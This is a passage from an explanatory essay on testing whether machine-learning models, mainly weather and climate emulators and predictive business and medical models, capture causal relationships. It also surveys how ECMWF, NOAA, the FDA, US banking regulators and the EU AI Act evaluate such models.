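| FengWu | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.76 | 4.49 |
| GraphCast | 0.17 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 5.73 |

FengWu predicted temperatures and winds most accurately at every lead time, but Pangu-Weather reproduced the relationships best from day 4 onwards. The ranking also varied by relationship. GraphCast did better than FengWu when the index was about to fall sharply but worse when it was about to fall slightly.

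A model may do poorly here even if it has learned the right dynamics. Some of the summaries cover up to 30 days, which is more history than the models receive, so the models may lack the information they need. Errors in individual forecasts can also cancel when the researchers average over a group of dates, so a good result can hide them.

### When both graphs share an error

Even perfect agreement between two graphs is weak evidence that a model responds correctly. In the earlier example, an unrecorded pressure drop moves the needle on Monday and strengthens the wind on Tuesday, so PCMCI draws an arrow from needle to wind. An emulator that generates Tuesday's wind by adding suitable random noise to Monday's needle reading can match the joint distribution of the observations exactly. Any algorithm will then return the same graph for the emulator's output and the observations, and F1 will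 be 1, even though pushing the needle changes the emulator's wind but not the real wind.

A causal discovery algorithm makes the same mistakes on a model as on the real system if the model reproduces the system's statistics. For example, when two effects cancel, PC returns the same wrong graph for both.

Disagreement is more informative, because if it is larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same model, the model's output differs statistically from the observations. But the cause may be harmless. Nowack and colleagues defined their 50 patterns from the reanalysis, so a climate model whose storm track lies slightly too far north could be missing arrows in its causal graph even if its storms develop correctly.

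A researcher also has less need to infer a graph from an emulator's output, because they can perturb each variable and measure the response directly, as Falasca did. Only the graph of the real system then depends on the assumptions of causal discovery.

### Adjusting for a confounder

A complete graph is unnecessary if the question is about one feature and the data include its confounders. In the original barometer example, suppose the station has recorded the true pressure drop C as well as the needle reading P. An analyst can then regress the wind on both by fitting Ŷ = aC + bP. Least squares requires the remaining error to be uncorrelated with each input, which gives two equations:

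Cov(C, Y) = a Var(C) + b Cov(C, P), or 2 = a + b

Cov(P, Y) = a Cov(C, P) + b Var(P), or 2 = a + 2b

The solution is a = 2 and b = 0. Because C blocks the only back-door path between needle and wind, b is the needle's effect on the wind. The forecast Ŷ = P fails the check because its slope with respect to the needle is 1, while the needle's actual effect is 0.

The result depends on how well the analyst has measured the confounder. Suppose the only record of the pressure comes from a second barometer, whose error is independent of the first's and has the same variance. The equations become 2 = 2a + b and 2 = a + 2b, so a and b are both 2/3, and adjustment has removed only a third of the needle's false effect. With the error-free barometer, both of the original equations become 2 = a + b, so adjustment cannot determine a or b.

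### Double machine learning

Real confounders are often numerous and have non-linear effects. Double machine learning handles them with flexible predictive models. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, describe three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature X from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome Y from the same confounders.
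3. Regress what is left of Y on what is left of X.

The estimated effect is

θ = Σ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)/Σ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)²,

where X̂ᵢ and Ŷᵢ are the two predictions for record i. In the barometer example, the pressure drop predicts the needle as C and the wind as 2C. The remainders are the instrument error E and the other influences N, which are independent, so θ is 0.

Removing the confounder from both variables makes the method less sensitive to prediction errors. Suppose both models predict 10% too low, giving 0.9C and 1.8C. The remainders are then 0.1C + E and 0.2C + N. Their covariance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the variance of the first is 1.01, so θ is about 0.02. Removing the confounder only from the needle, with the same 10% error, would give an estimate of about 0.2.

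### Which customers will renew?

Dillon and colleagues, including SHAP developer Lundberg, tested the method on a simulated business with 10,000 subscribers. They trained a tree-based model to predict who would renew and used SHAP to show how its predictions varied with each feature. Because they had written the simulation, they also knew the true effects.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the model | Explanation |
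|---|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | positive | positive | independent of the other causes |
| Sales calls | positive | positive but too weak | part of the effect runs through another feature, customer interactions |
| Advertising spend | none | positive | usage and recent upgrades raise both spending and renewals |
| Discount | small positive | negative | customers who need the product less get larger discounts |
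| Bugs reported | none | positive | customers who need the product more report more bugs |

The model could forecast revenue well, but a manager who used it to decide what to change would spend more on advertising and offer fewer discounts.

The data included usage and the time since the last upgrade, so double machine learning could correct the error about advertising. It found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85). A high P-value doesn't prove that an effect is zero, and here advertising spend varied little independently of usage and upgrades. Apart from the boost after an upgrade, the simulation set spend to usage multiplied by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99. If usage and upgrades had determined spend exactly, the method could not have estimated the separate effect of advertising.

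The method failed for discounts, because nobody had measured how much each customer needed the product. In a linear model, leaving out a confounder changes the estimate to

true effect + (effect of need on renewal) × (slope of need on discount).

Need raises renewals, and customers with large discounts have less need, so the second term is negative. It is also large, because a discount adds at most 0.025 to the score that determines renewal, while a one-standard-deviation increase in need directly adds about 0.18. Double machine learning therefore estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive.

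The predictive model and the separate estimate both give discounts a negative effect on renewals, so an analyst who compared only those two would wrongly conclude that the model had the right sign. Methods that rely on adjusting for measured confounders cannot reveal the mistake.

Dillon and colleagues recommend randomisation, ideally through an experiment. A company that can't assign a treatment at random may be able to encourage a random group of customers to take it up. Suppose that emailing a random half of customers about a new product feature raises use of the feature by 10 percentage points and renewals by 2. If the email affects renewals only through use of the feature, using it raises renewals by 2/10, or 20 percentage points, among the customers whom the email persuaded to use it. Analysts can also compare groups that received a treatment at different times, or customers just above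 and just below a cut-off for receiving it.

Choosing what to adjust for also requires causal knowledge. Adjusting for customer interactions would remove part of the effect of sales calls, because the calls cause the interactions. Dillon and colleagues think it is generally safer to adjust for a feature when in doubt. This is reasonable when the main risk is missing a confounder, but adjusting for a common effect can create a false association, as in the graphs Zhao and Hastie discuss.

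### Emulators with a causal graph inside

Developers can also use causal discovery to choose a model's inputs. In *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*, Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025) built a simple emulator this way to compare with their own. It reduced maps of surface temperature to regional patterns, used PCMCI to find the causes of each pattern, and predicted each pattern from those causes alone. Its simulated climate varied far too little. The standard deviation of the El Niño index was 0.35, compared with 0.93 in the physics-based simulation used for training.

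Their own emulator, PICABU, learns the patterns and the graph together. It assigns every point on the map to one hidden variable and predicts next month's hidden variables from those of the previous five months, using a limited number of arrows in the graph. In long simulations, it generates several candidates for each month and favours those with a realistic mix of large and small temperature patterns. PICABU's El Niño index had a standard deviation of 1.05, which was closer to the correct value than the results from the PCMCI emulator or a transformer without a causal graph (0.62).

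Hickman and colleagues also tested whether the graph helps in a warmer climate. They trained PICABU on a simulated pre-industrial climate and gave it starting states from simulations of 2070–2100. It predicted the next month better than two other versions, one without the limit on arrows and one without another constraint used to identify the graph, although all three had done about equally well in the pre-industrial climate. PICABU may have done better because its causal arrows are correct, or because limiting the arrows makes any model simpler, and simpler models often cope better with new data. A comparison with an equally sparse but deliberately wrong graph could distinguish these explanations.

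Because PICABU has an explicit graph, a user can set one hidden variable and see how the effect spreads. When Hickman and colleagues strengthened El Niño in November 1851 of the simulation, PICABU predicted higher temperatures around the world. The direction is plausible, but they did not check the size of the response by making the same change in the physics-based model. *Disentangling regional impacts of joint teleconnections using causal representation learning* (2026) presents another method that learns climate patterns together with their effects and can generate such what-if cases.

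PICABU has no input for greenhouse gases. *Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) adds them through a global variable that carbon dioxide and methane affect. It also includes soot and sulphur dioxide, which affect only the regions where they occur. The researchers trained this emulator on the past and two scenarios of future emissions, then tested it on a third with stronger warming. It predicted an average global temperature of 1.41 in standardised units, compared with 1.24 in the physics-based model and 1.47 from a simple method that scales a fixed pattern of warming. The causal emulator's advantage over the simple method was small, though it reproduced the rhythm of El Niño much better.

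In the emulator, adding soot over East Asia warmed the region and adding sulphur dioxide cooled it, as physics predicts. But adding methane cooled the planet, when it should have warmed it. The paper attributes this error to the strong correlation between methane and carbon dioxide, the same kind of problem that ACE had with carbon dioxide and sea temperature. The developers had correctly drawn the arrow from methane to global temperature themselves, so an emulator with the right causal link can still get the effect wrong.

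The causal arrows that such emulators learn for themselves are also hard to check, because nobody knows the climate's true causal graph. *Learning General Causal Structures with Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis* (2025) compares its arrows with wind directions instead. This is a sensible check for heat that the wind carries, but it is less suited to influences that reach distant regions by other routes.

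### Do causal features transfer better?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found that predictors restricted to causal features did not transfer better to new settings. This challenges one argument for building in causal knowledge, which is that causes should remain good predictors when conditions change. For example, a new barometer changes the relation between needle and wind but not the effect of pressure on wind.

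Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why methods that seek stable relations often perform worse than ordinary training. The available data are usually not enough to identify which features have a stable relation with the outcome, and even when they are, those features may predict poorly.

The barometer example illustrates the second reason. Suppose the station records only the needle. A forecaster who uses only causal features then has none, and must always predict the average wind. That forecast is perfectly stable, but the old rule Ŷ = P is more accurate with any new barometer whose error has a variance below 3.

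Variables caused by the outcome can also remain useful predictors in a new population. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. If skin tone changes how one symptom appears but not the other, a model that uses both causes and the unaffected symptom remains valid in the new population and may predict better than one that uses only the causes.

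A doctor may not know whether the second symptom is affected, but data from a few patients in the new population can help them find out. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of patients needed depends on Δ, the difference in mean squared error between the candidate models in the new population. With enough data from the old population and a limited shift in the features, their method needs on the order of 1/Δ new records to choose the better of two models. If Δ is 0.01, it needs roughly 100 records, ignoring constants, while ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 10,000. They also prove that no method can reliably succeed with far fewer than 1/Δ records. Large changes in conditions tend to make Δ larger, so causal knowledge helps most when the new population differs greatly from the old one.

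These results concern prediction in a new setting, where nobody manipulates the features.

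## How should the evidence be weighed before a model is used for decisions?

The evidence needed for a model depends on how the model will be used. Forecasting under unchanged conditions only requires correlations that persist. If conditions are going to change, the relations in the model must still hold after that particular change. Choosing an intervention is more demanding still, because the model must respond to the intervention as the real system would.

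### Starting from the use

A model's inputs can change even when the weather behaves as before. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a data-driven model called AIFS, which starts each forecast from an analysis made by the centre's physics-based system. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded that system, strengthening the coupling between ocean and atmosphere and changing how it represents sea ice (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when the old version of AIFS started from the new analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. ECMWF removed nearly all of the loss of accuracy by fine-tuning the new version of AIFS on data from the upgraded system.

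The model's role in a decision also matters. In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks drug developers to define the question and the model's exact role before they plan any tests. The risk depends on how much the model influences the answer and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one hypothetical example, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and the FDA rates the risk as high. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

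In the drug-trial example, all participants in the earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after each dose. If the developer trained the model to predict which reactions became life-threatening, prompt treatment could have made some vulnerable people look safe, as intensive care did for pneumonia patients with asthma. New test data from the same kind of trial would not reveal the problem. The problem would matter less if the model instead predicted whether a reaction starts.

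The table matches the main tools to these uses. It leaves out sensitivity tests that have no outside reference, because they only measure how a model responds and can't show whether the response is right.

| Tool | Main use | What a pass supports | What a failure shows | What neither settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out data | forecasting in unchanged conditions | accuracy on similar data | too little accuracy even there | the response to any change |
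| Score in new conditions, such as another hospital | forecasting in changed conditions | accuracy under that change | probable reliance on something that changed | other changes, and the effect of acting |
| Attribution scores | finding suspect features, for any use | the model uses features that experts expect | the model uses an unexpected feature, perhaps a harmless suppressor | whether the feature affects the outcome |
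| Comparison with an adjoint or a simulated response | changed conditions, interventions | the right response to that change | an error in the model or the reference | changes of another size or kind |
| Physics test | changed conditions, interventions | consistency with the law in the cases tried | a physical error, if the law fixes the answer | whatever the law leaves open |
| Comparison of causal graphs | changed conditions | statistics similar to the observations | different statistics | whether either graph is correct |
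| Effect estimate adjusted for measured confounders | choosing an intervention | agreement with the estimate | an error in the model or the estimate | confounding that nobody measured |
| Experiment on the real system | choosing an intervention | the right effect in the group studied | the wrong effect in that group | other groups and conditions |

### How much should a pass count?

Suppose an analyst finds that a model depends on some feature, and gives even odds that the dependence is physical. Imagine 100 such models, 50 of them sound in this sense and 50 unsound. If 90% of sound models and 60% of unsound ones pass a test, then 45 sound and 30 unsound models pass. The probability that a model that passed is sound is 45/75, or 0.60. If only 10% of unsound models pass, the numbers are 45 and 5, and the probability is 0.90. In general,

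P(sound | pass) = pa/[pa + (1 − p)b],

where p is the probability before the test, a is the share of sound models that pass, and b is the share of unsound models that pass. Sound models do equally well on both tests. The 0.90 comes entirely from the fact that unsound models rarely pass the stricter one.

A plausible attribution map is usually weak evidence that a model is sound, because unsound models often produce one too. A model that relies on a shortcut may also use some genuine signs, and the map will show both. In the planted-shortcut studies, maps from faulty and normal models often looked much alike. Editing the suspect feature and measuring the response is a stricter test, since the output of a model that depends heavily on a hospital tag will almost certainly change when someone removes the tag.

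The percentages above are illustrative. To measure the real values, researchers need models whose faults they already know, which is why HydroTuring ran its tests on both correct and deliberately faulty models.

A failure can be more informative than a pass. In the weaker test, 5 sound and 20 unsound models fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is sound from 0.50 to 0.20. But sound models can have strange-looking maps, for example when they use a suppressor variable. If only 70% of sound models pass, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.43, and the analyst should investigate further before rejecting the model.

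How much a pass should count also depends on how likely the model was to be sound before the test. For example, even before testing, the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained were likely to have learned shortcuts. If only 10 of 100 such models were sound, 9 sound and 9 unsound models would pass the stricter test, so a model that passed would have an even chance of being sound.

The required probability that the model is sound depends on the stakes. If using a sound model brings a gain g and using an unsound one causes a loss c, using the model is beneficial on average only when the probability that it is sound exceeds c/(c + g). When the loss is nine times the gain, that threshold is 0.90. A pass on the weaker test, which gives a probability of 0.60, would justify using the model only if the loss were less than one and a half times the gain.

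### Tests that share a flaw

Passing a second test adds evidence only if a model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model passes two tests of the weaker kind. If the results are independent among sound models and among unsound ones, the second pass raises the probability that the model is sound from 0.60 to 0.69. If every model that passes one test also passes the other, the probability stays at 0.60.

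In the simulated subscription business, the predictive model and double machine learning both got the effect of discounts wrong because of the same unmeasured confounder. Running a third method on the same records would have added little evidence.

Tests of an emulator can overlap in the same way. In the El Niño study, two of the three checks examined only the network, so a network with consistently wrong physics could have passed both. The comparison of sensitivity fidelity in a convecting fluid added separate evidence, because its reference came from the fluid's equations.

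Good evidence combines tests that rest on different assumptions. DeGrave and colleagues combined a test on images from other hospitals, attribution maps and edited images. Performance could have dropped on the other hospitals' images because the patients differed, and the maps could have been misleading, but neither problem would explain the large effect of swapping the letters on the X-rays.

### When the model and physics disagree

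If a tool indicates that a model has learned something unphysical, the model, the tool or the physical expectation may be wrong. The study of Cyclone Xynthia did not resolve one such case, in which the network's forecast of winds near the surface depended on conditions high in the atmosphere for no known physical reason.

A researcher could start by changing only those high-level conditions and rerunning the network. If the winds near the surface barely respond, the sensitivity map was misleading for changes of that size. If they respond as the map predicts, the network does depend on those conditions, and the researcher can make the same change in a physics-based model. No response in the physics-based model would suggest that the network is wrong, while a similar response would suggest that the expectation is wrong.

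The comparison is only as reliable as the physics-based model, which may represent the upper atmosphere poorly. Repeating the experiment with a second model would help if it represented that region differently. Researchers could also check the result against past weather, if they can find days with similar conditions lower down but different conditions high up.

For rivers, the expected response to warming is itself in doubt, because it varies between process-based models depending on their formula for evaporative demand. Hydrologists can't warm a catchment by 4 °C, but they could study years that were unusually warm but not unusually sunny to separate the effects of temperature and sunlight, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary records.

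Sometimes stating the question precisely resolves the disagreement. The pneumonia models were right about asthma patients who received the usual care. But the hospital wanted to decide who could go home, so it needed the doctors' knowledge of what would happen without that care.

### How experts come to accept what they expect

Even careful experts can come to trust a faulty model. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explanations that imitate human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding. This is made worse when people investigate explanations that look wrong but tend to stop once an explanation looks right. In the subscription example, a manager would probably have questioned the finding that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. The apparent benefit of advertising would have seemed normal, although it was equally wrong to interpret it as causal.

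Attribution maps can also be interpreted in very different ways. The COVID-19 maps highlighted the lungs in some places and the letters in others, so a radiologist who expected the model to be sound could have taken them as support.

Choosing between methods has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst tries three attribution methods and reports the map that looks most plausible. Each method produces a plausible map for 90% of sound models and 60% of unsound ones, independently of the others. At least one map will then look plausible for 99.9% of sound models and 93.6% of unsound ones. If the model was equally likely to be sound or unsound beforehand, the reported map raises the probability that it is sound from 0.50 to only 0.52.

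As one remedy, experts could write down, before they see any maps, which results would count against the model. They could also judge maps from sound models and from copies with planted faults, without knowing which are which. The share of faulty copies they accept directly estimates b in the formula above.

Rejecting every unfamiliar explanation would also be a mistake. Vinuesa and colleagues point out that a correct explanation may not fit the concepts and scales that experts normally use. The upper-atmosphere experiment is useful here because its result is the same whether or not the dependence seems natural to anyone.

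### What institutions ask for in late 2026

Vinuesa and colleagues want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They propose that certifiers compare explanations with physical laws, examine how explanations behave in unfamiliar conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty. Consistency is a weak safeguard by itself, because the barometer forecast Ŷ = P has the same slope in every record and its explanations would never look inconsistent. Comparing explanations with physical laws is more promising, especially if certifiers also change the inputs and check the model's output directly.

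The main institutions that have adopted or regulate such models still rely mostly on performance, and their published criteria do not demand causal evidence.

The weather centre ECMWF tracks its forecasts with headline scores agreed with its member states. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS had errors 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables. For the 2026 upgrade, ECMWF's *Scorecard* compared the new version with the old one region by region on forecasts from January to March. Users could also test the new forecasts before the switch.

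ECMWF also looks at physical behaviour. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes limits built into the model to keep its output physically consistent, which substantially improved forecasts of rain and snow. The centre's evaluation team keeps searching for what ECMWF calls "strange behaviours in AIFS". Clare and colleagues show that the new version correctly forms the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, whereas the old one had vertical winds that were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. This improvement did not directly raise the model's scores, so a centre that looked only at scores could have missed the original fault.

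The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its AI model, AIGFS, in December 2025. NOAA's *Change Log* supports the decision by reporting that AIGFS forecast large-scale weather patterns and hurricane tracks better than the agency's physics-based model. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) likewise lists only forecast improvements, such as more accurate predictions of hurricane intensity and rainfall. In June 2026 the agency added its AI models to its verification websites, according to the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026).

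Performance scores reveal some weaknesses. NOAA (2025) found that a hybrid of its AI and physics-based ensembles predicted hurricane tracks better, but intensity worse, than the physics-based ensemble alone. Such scores can't show whether a model responds correctly to a change in its starting state. AIGFS is a fine-tuned version of GraphCast, in which a disturbance to the jet stream wrongly stayed in place. Fine-tuning may or may not have corrected this error, which matters little for reading tomorrow's forecast but a great deal for using the model's sensitivities in data assimilation.

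The FDA's draft framework for models used in drug regulation has seven steps, from defining the question to deciding whether the model is adequate for its role. Developers should describe the model's inputs, design and training data, and report its performance on independent test data with confidence intervals. If people will make decisions with the model's help, developers should evaluate the people and the model together.

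The FDA acknowledges that it can be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. It therefore asks developers to be transparent about how they built the model, but does not require them to explain individual predictions or show that a feature has a causal effect. They may still submit such evidence, and the FDA can request more information about high-risk models. When the evidence for a model is too weak, one option is to reduce the model's influence on the decision by adding other evidence, as the batch measurements do for the vials.

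The FDA took the framework's main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. A reviewer can read a physics-based model's causal assumptions in its equations, but learns less from a similar description of a neural network, because a list of its features and parameters doesn't state any causal assumptions.

The FDA's framework is not binding, and the agency still describes it as a draft on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The journalist Kelly Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departure of the commissioner and other senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

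In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It divides validation into checking a model's design, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring it over time. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. Explanation is therefore optional, and comparison could miss a shortcut that two models learned from the same loans.

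The regulators recognise that models can share flaws, and advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough authority to have a model changed. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but KPMG (2026) notes that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including these.

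The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest towards requiring explanation. High-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, must be suitably accurate and robust, and transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The people who oversee these systems must be able to guard against relying on them too much. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring.

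The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not include evidence that those elements cause the outcome. A loan applicant could learn that income counted in their favour without learning whether earning more would raise their score or make them more likely to repay.
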